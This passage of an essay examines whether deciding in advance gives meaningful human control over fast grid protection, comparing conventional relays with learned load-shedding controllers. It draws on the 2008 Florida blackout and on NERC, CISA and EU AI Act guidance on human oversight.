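A distance relay measures impedance, which is only an indirect sign of a fault. In 2003 a heavy load on the Sammis–Star line produced an impedance reading like that of a fault, and the line's zone 3 relay responded to it, much as the program responded to snow. The later rule on relay loadability made such relays track faults better. No relay tracks them perfectly, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people have to decide how much reliability is enough for a given purpose.

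Fixed settings don't track changes in human reasons as well. Engineers may care more about security once several lines have failed, but an ordinary relay keeps applying its original settings.

Tracing is easier, because an engineer calculated the setting and can explain it, but it can still fail in practice. The engineers who set the Beck relays knew when the relays would trip, but the control-room operators in 1965 did not. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that users have a duty to check whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers have a duty to make that check possible. Without knowing the trip setting, the operators could not check the relays against the day's power flows.

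### Applying them to a learned controller

Suppose a company trains a controller to cut load when the voltage fails to recover after a fault. If all the simulated emergencies are on hot afternoons, the controller may learn to act only when demand is high. It would then do well in further tests from the same simulator but cut too little load on a mild evening. To find the error, engineers would have to vary the conditions separately, for example by repeating a voltage dip with low demand. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not rule out machine learning merely because it is probabilistic.

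A learned controller could track human reasons better than a relay can, since it could use more measurements and change its response after several lines had failed. But the more conditions it takes into account, the harder it is for a person to understand.

An engineer can meet the tracing condition without following every calculation. It might be enough to know which situations the tests covered, the largest action the runtime check will allow, and what happens if the controller fails. Knowing only the controller's average score would not be enough. As with the weapon, there is a risk that the vendor's staff know what the training left out but the utility's engineer, who signs the approval, does not.

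### The argument for advance control

The case for counting a decision made in advance as human control has five premises:

1. People choose the rule that the device will apply.
2. They can foresee what it will do.
3. They can change the rule.
4. They answer for the result.
5. Control does not require a person to decide at the moment of action.

If all five hold, people control a relay that acts in a tenth of a second, although nobody is watching it.

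Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite two critics of autonomous weapons, Asaro and O'Connell, who hold that a person must make a "near-time decision" to start each attack. They also cite Roorda, who argues that commanders keep control if they follow NATO's targeting procedures before launching the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda on timing, but they doubt that following procedures is enough, because a commander can do so without understanding the weapon.

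The argument for deciding in advance depends largely on whether a person on the spot could learn something that would change the decision. Someone watching just before a weapon strikes might see that the target is a civilian. Nobody can learn anything in the tenth of a second after a short circuit, and the relay already measures the current and voltage that matter. The argument is therefore stronger for a line relay than for a weapon. It is weak when people still have time to assess the situation, as they did with the overloaded lines in Ohio that the zone 3 relays disconnected.

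### Approval without understanding

Engineers choose a relay's threshold directly. With a learned controller, they choose the training goal and then approve the resulting controller, so it is doubtful that they have chosen the rule it follows. Approval can also become a formality. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven quote a description of a person whose whole task is "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on".

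One reply is that people can still choose the limits, the list of permitted actions and the fallback, and that these matter more than the controller's inner workings. Another is that approval is a real choice if the approver is free to reject the controller and has evidence that would expose a bad one. The amount of evidence matters because a controller that fails in 1 percent of emergencies has about a 37 percent chance of passing 100 randomly chosen tests, and about a 5 percent chance of passing 300. Both figures apply only to emergencies like those in the tests.

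Approval of conventional devices can be just as meaningless, as when Southern California Edison put the San Onofre scheme into service without studying its effect on the grid. The objection is fair, but it applies to careless approval of any device. A learned controller is different because even a careful engineer may not understand it well enough, and then people control only the limits set on it.

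### Events that no one foresaw

An engineer can foresee what a device will do without foreseeing how that will affect the grid. In Spain in 2025, the load-shedding relays disconnected load at the frequencies they were set to, as anyone who had read the plan could have predicted. But the disconnections raised a voltage that was already too high. A critic could reasonably say that people have little control over an action if they don't know its consequences.

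A person in the control room would not have foreseen the consequences either, and would have acted later. People can also reduce surprises by using the N-1 rule and operating envelopes to keep the grid in conditions they have studied. Similarly, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a city can give self-driving cars a separate lane if they can't deal safely with cyclists.

Some events will still be outside anything people studied. Saying that anyone controls the outcome of such an event would be misleading, but people did decide to run the risk. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare this to settling an important matter by tossing a coin, where whoever decides to toss it has to accept responsibility for the result. With a learned controller, people may be unable to foresee even the action, but with a runtime check they at least know how large it can be.

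### Responsibility spread over many owners

Someone can change the rule, but often it is not the organization that needs the change. PJM, for example, could not alter the settings that moved 4,000 MW of data centers to backup power in July 2026. It is also hard to assign responsibility for the result when different companies' settings combine badly, as those of the S Line and San Onofre schemes did in the southwestern blackout of 2011.

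The usual reply is that the law can make one body responsible for the combination. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat such rules as part of control, because people's responsibility for an outcome depends partly on the duties of their position. North American standards now require a planning coordinator to check how remedial action schemes interact. Comparable duties for data centers are still awaiting approval. The premises about changing the rule and answering for it therefore hold on only some parts of the grid, and a new controller could meet them in one company's network but not in a neighboring company's.

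### People who had no say

A load-shedding relay carries out a choice about who loses power, and the people it disconnects usually had no part in that choice. The tracking condition does not help them much, because it requires the system to respond to some person's reasons without specifying whose. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can be under meaningful human control and still pursue bad goals.

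Human control over a decision doesn't make it fair to the people affected. The Texas operators who ordered power cuts in 2021 were in control, but the people they cut off had no more say than if relays had done it. Letting a regulator set the priorities for cuts in public would answer this objection, whether the device follows a setting or a learned model.

### What official texts ask for

NERC's white paper of November 2024 would give the control-room operator the final say on actions that AI generates. This suits the tools the paper mainly covers, which advise people over minutes, but it cannot apply literally to a decision that lasts 100 milliseconds. A person waiting for a single expected signal needs about 200 to 250 milliseconds just to press a button, without judging whether the action is right. For a controller that fast, the final say could only be an earlier decision about whether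 to switch it on and within what limits. Insisting on the literal meaning would require keeping learned controllers out of such decisions.

CISA and ASD's ACSC, the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies, and their partners published more flexible guidance in December 2025. They advise owners of critical infrastructure to "limit" AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, citing safety and delay. They warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them. They also advise owners to make sure every process using AI can return to conventional automation or manual control. They are stricter about language models, writing that these "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions for industrial equipment.

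The agencies suggest using safety thresholds or independent sensors to create points where a person can step in. On a 100-millisecond timescale, a person can step in only between events. For example, an owner could let a learned controller act once, then hand control to conventional relays until someone had examined what it did.

The EU's AI Act is binding law, but its rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that an amendment, in effect since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those in critical infrastructure. For systems built into regulated products, the rules start on 2 August 2028, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

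On electricity, the Act covers AI that companies intend to use as a "safety component" in managing and operating the supply. An ordinary relay is outside the Act, because it only carries out rules that people wrote. The European Commission's draft guidelines set three conditions for a high-risk system of this kind, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing:

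- Its intended purpose is to be a safety component, which means that it directly protects the infrastructure from physical harm.
- It works in the management and operation of the supply.
- The organization using it is one that the government has designated as a critical entity.

A learned load-shedding controller at a national grid operator would probably meet all three. A demand forecast would not, because other systems handle safety.

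The line is less clear for tools that advise people. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of draft examples, classifies AI that detects anomalies to support decisions about grid stability as high-risk, but exempts AI that detects anomalies for a human operator to check. A company with such a tool could find support for either classification. An operator's presence does not change the classification of a controller that acts by itself. Arthur Cox, another law firm, explains that high-risk systems are required to have human oversight, and that having it does not remove them from the category.

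Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, decide not to use it, override or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state. The oversight measures must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting in which it works. If a controller cuts load in 100 milliseconds, nobody can override its output before it takes effect. An operator can still decide beforehand not to use the controller, and can reverse its action by reconnecting customers some minutes later. The text of the article allows a regulator either to accept that as effective oversight or to decide that the function is unsuitable for AI.

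According to McCann FitzGerald, these rules do not apply to a system in use before 2 December 2027 unless its design changes significantly, although public authorities must make theirs comply by 2 August 2030. A private grid company could therefore install a learned controller in November 2027 and run it for years without complying, unless retraining counts as a significant change.

### Why overriding automation is hard

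The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers automate the tasks they understand well and leave people the ones they could not work out how to automate. People then have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which is when the work is hardest, and they have had little practice because the automation normally does it. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, since people so rarely have to step in.

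She also saw a problem with asking people to check a computer's decisions. If the computer decides faster than they can, or uses more information, they cannot verify each decision as it is made and can only judge whether the overall result looks acceptable.

For protection, this means that operators take over only after the 100-millisecond decision, with lines open and customers disconnected. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. They recommend training people to check its output against other evidence, such as separate voltage or temperature readings. Companies can let such practice lapse even with conventional equipment, as ERCOT did when it missed load-shedding drills in 2020.

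### Florida, 26 February 2008

A person caused the Florida blackout of 2008 by overriding automatic protection. The relays were conventional, and most were electromechanical devices with no software. The trouble began with a faulty switch at Flagami, a Florida Power & Light (FPL) substation in west Miami. The switch connected a reactor to the 138 kV grid. On two days that February, a dispatcher tried to open it and a relay tripped a circuit breaker instead. FPL sent a field engineer to find out why.

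The engineer turned off the main protection for the equipment and the backup that would act if a breaker failed. The equipment stayed live without either for about 37 minutes, according to FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2009). The engineer told the dispatcher about the main protection, but the dispatcher later said he had not understood that any protection was off. The system operator, who supervised the dispatchers, was supposed to assess such a change and act within 30 minutes. He had enough time to do so, but nobody told him about the change and his screens did not show it.

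The dispatcher then opened the switch at the engineer's request. The switch's contacts had fused, and a broken indicator had falsely shown that it still held its insulating gas. An electric arc formed and spread to nearby equipment, causing a short circuit. Because the local protection was off, relays at other substations had to clear the fault, which took about 1.7 seconds.

The delay disrupted the grid across much of the state. Generators near Miami sped up during the fault and slowed sharply after it. Frequency in southeastern Florida fell from 60.64 to 59.38 Hz in 1.3 seconds, according to the Florida Reliability Coordinating Council (FRCC, 2008), which oversaw the region's grid. The grid lost 22 transmission lines and 4,300 MW of generation, including two nuclear units. About 950,000 customer accounts lost power, and all had it back within about three hours. Automatic load shedding cut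 some 2,300 MW of demand, and FRCC found that this appeared to have kept the disturbance from spreading further.

Making a relay wait for a person would probably cause a similar delay. Local protection normally clears such a fault in about a tenth of a second, but a control-room operator who had to confirm each trip could hardly have acted faster than the distant relays, which took 1.7 seconds.

FPL first said that the engineer had acted "without authorization" and against standard procedures, as reported in T&D World's *Florida Outage* (2008). FRCC agreed that he had gone against documented practice. But it also found that FPL had let him make the decision alone, without an adequate procedure for his supervisors or the control room to approve such a step.

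FRCC was responsible for overseeing the region but had contracted the work to FPL's control room. The system operator on duty was therefore also the region's reliability coordinator, so this oversight was not independent. FPL agreed to a $25 million penalty without admitting any violation, and FERC (2010) approved a separate settlement with FRCC.

### Stopping a controller and disabling it beforehand

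"Override" can mean stopping a controller during an event or disabling it before one. The time people have to do either depends on the device.

| Device | Stopping it during the event | Disabling it beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Line relay (written settings) | Impossible | Possible, but dangerous unless other protection covers the line |
| Learned load shedding (simulation only) | Too late for the first cut, perhaps possible for later ones | Possible if conventional relays take over |
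| French zone controller (written equations) | Sometimes possible | Possible if operators can limit the flows themselves |
| Learned voltage control every five minutes (trial) | Possible between actions | Possible |

The only real way for people to override a fast controller is to disable it beforehand, and the Florida engineer's case shows how dangerous that can be. Turning off a factory robot usually makes it safer, but turning off a relay removes a defense against faults that can still happen. During those 37 minutes, a single fault at Flagami could black out part of the state, so the grid was no longer N-1 secure, and the control room did not know.

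Technology can catch only some of these cases. FRCC found no practical way to monitor every circuit that an engineer can open with a test switch, so companies have to rely on procedures as well. The simplest procedure is to disconnect the equipment before turning off its protection. If the equipment has to stay live, a second person should approve the change, control room operators should confirm that they understand it, and at least one layer of local protection should stay on. The off switch for a learned controller should start a conventional device that is already set and tested, so that an operator who distrusts the controller can turn it off without leaving the grid undefended.

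### When advance control deserves the name

A decision made in advance is human control in more than form if it meets these conditions:

- The event really is too fast for a person, so the device does not use up time in which somebody could have decided.
- A named person approved the rule or the limits, had the evidence to judge them, and could have refused.
- That person can say what the device will do in the conditions the grid may be in, or at least the most it can do.
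- Tests show that the device responds to the danger itself and not to something that usually comes with it.
- The control room knows the settings that matter and whether the device is on.
- Somebody has both the power and the duty to correct the rule, with a deadline, and keeps the records needed to find errors.
- Nobody can disable the device alone, and another defense takes over when it is off.
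- A body that answers to the public sets the priorities for who loses power.

A well-run relay can meet all of these, although the relays at Beck in 1965 and Flagami in 2008 did not. A learned controller with a strict runtime check might meet them too, but no grid company has yet publicly shown one doing so at relay speed.

Some people would reject advance control even then. Requiring a human decision close to the time of each action on the grid would mean giving up ordinary line relays and accepting long faults like the one in Florida. Others hold that letting a machine control life and death is wrong in principle, however advanced the machine is. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite the Holy See as taking this position on weapons. Power cuts can kill, so anyone who holds this view but accepts load-shedding relays would have to explain why. One possible answer is that the relay does not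 choose anyone to harm.

Liu and Xu distinguish automation that follows fixed rules from systems that decide for themselves, and argue that in high-risk operations AI should only support people, who make the final decision. Their view could allow a relay but would rule out a learned controller doing the same job, even if the controller made fewer mistakes.

An opinion post on Energy Central, a power industry site, reaches a similar conclusion for a more practical reason. It argues that an AI agent should never control a system that runs the grid, because nobody can fully audit a large language model or be sure that a corrected problem won't return in another form. The argument is convincing for language models. It is weaker for a small neural network if engineers have proved that its output stays within a limit, though they would still have to show that the limit is safe for the grid.
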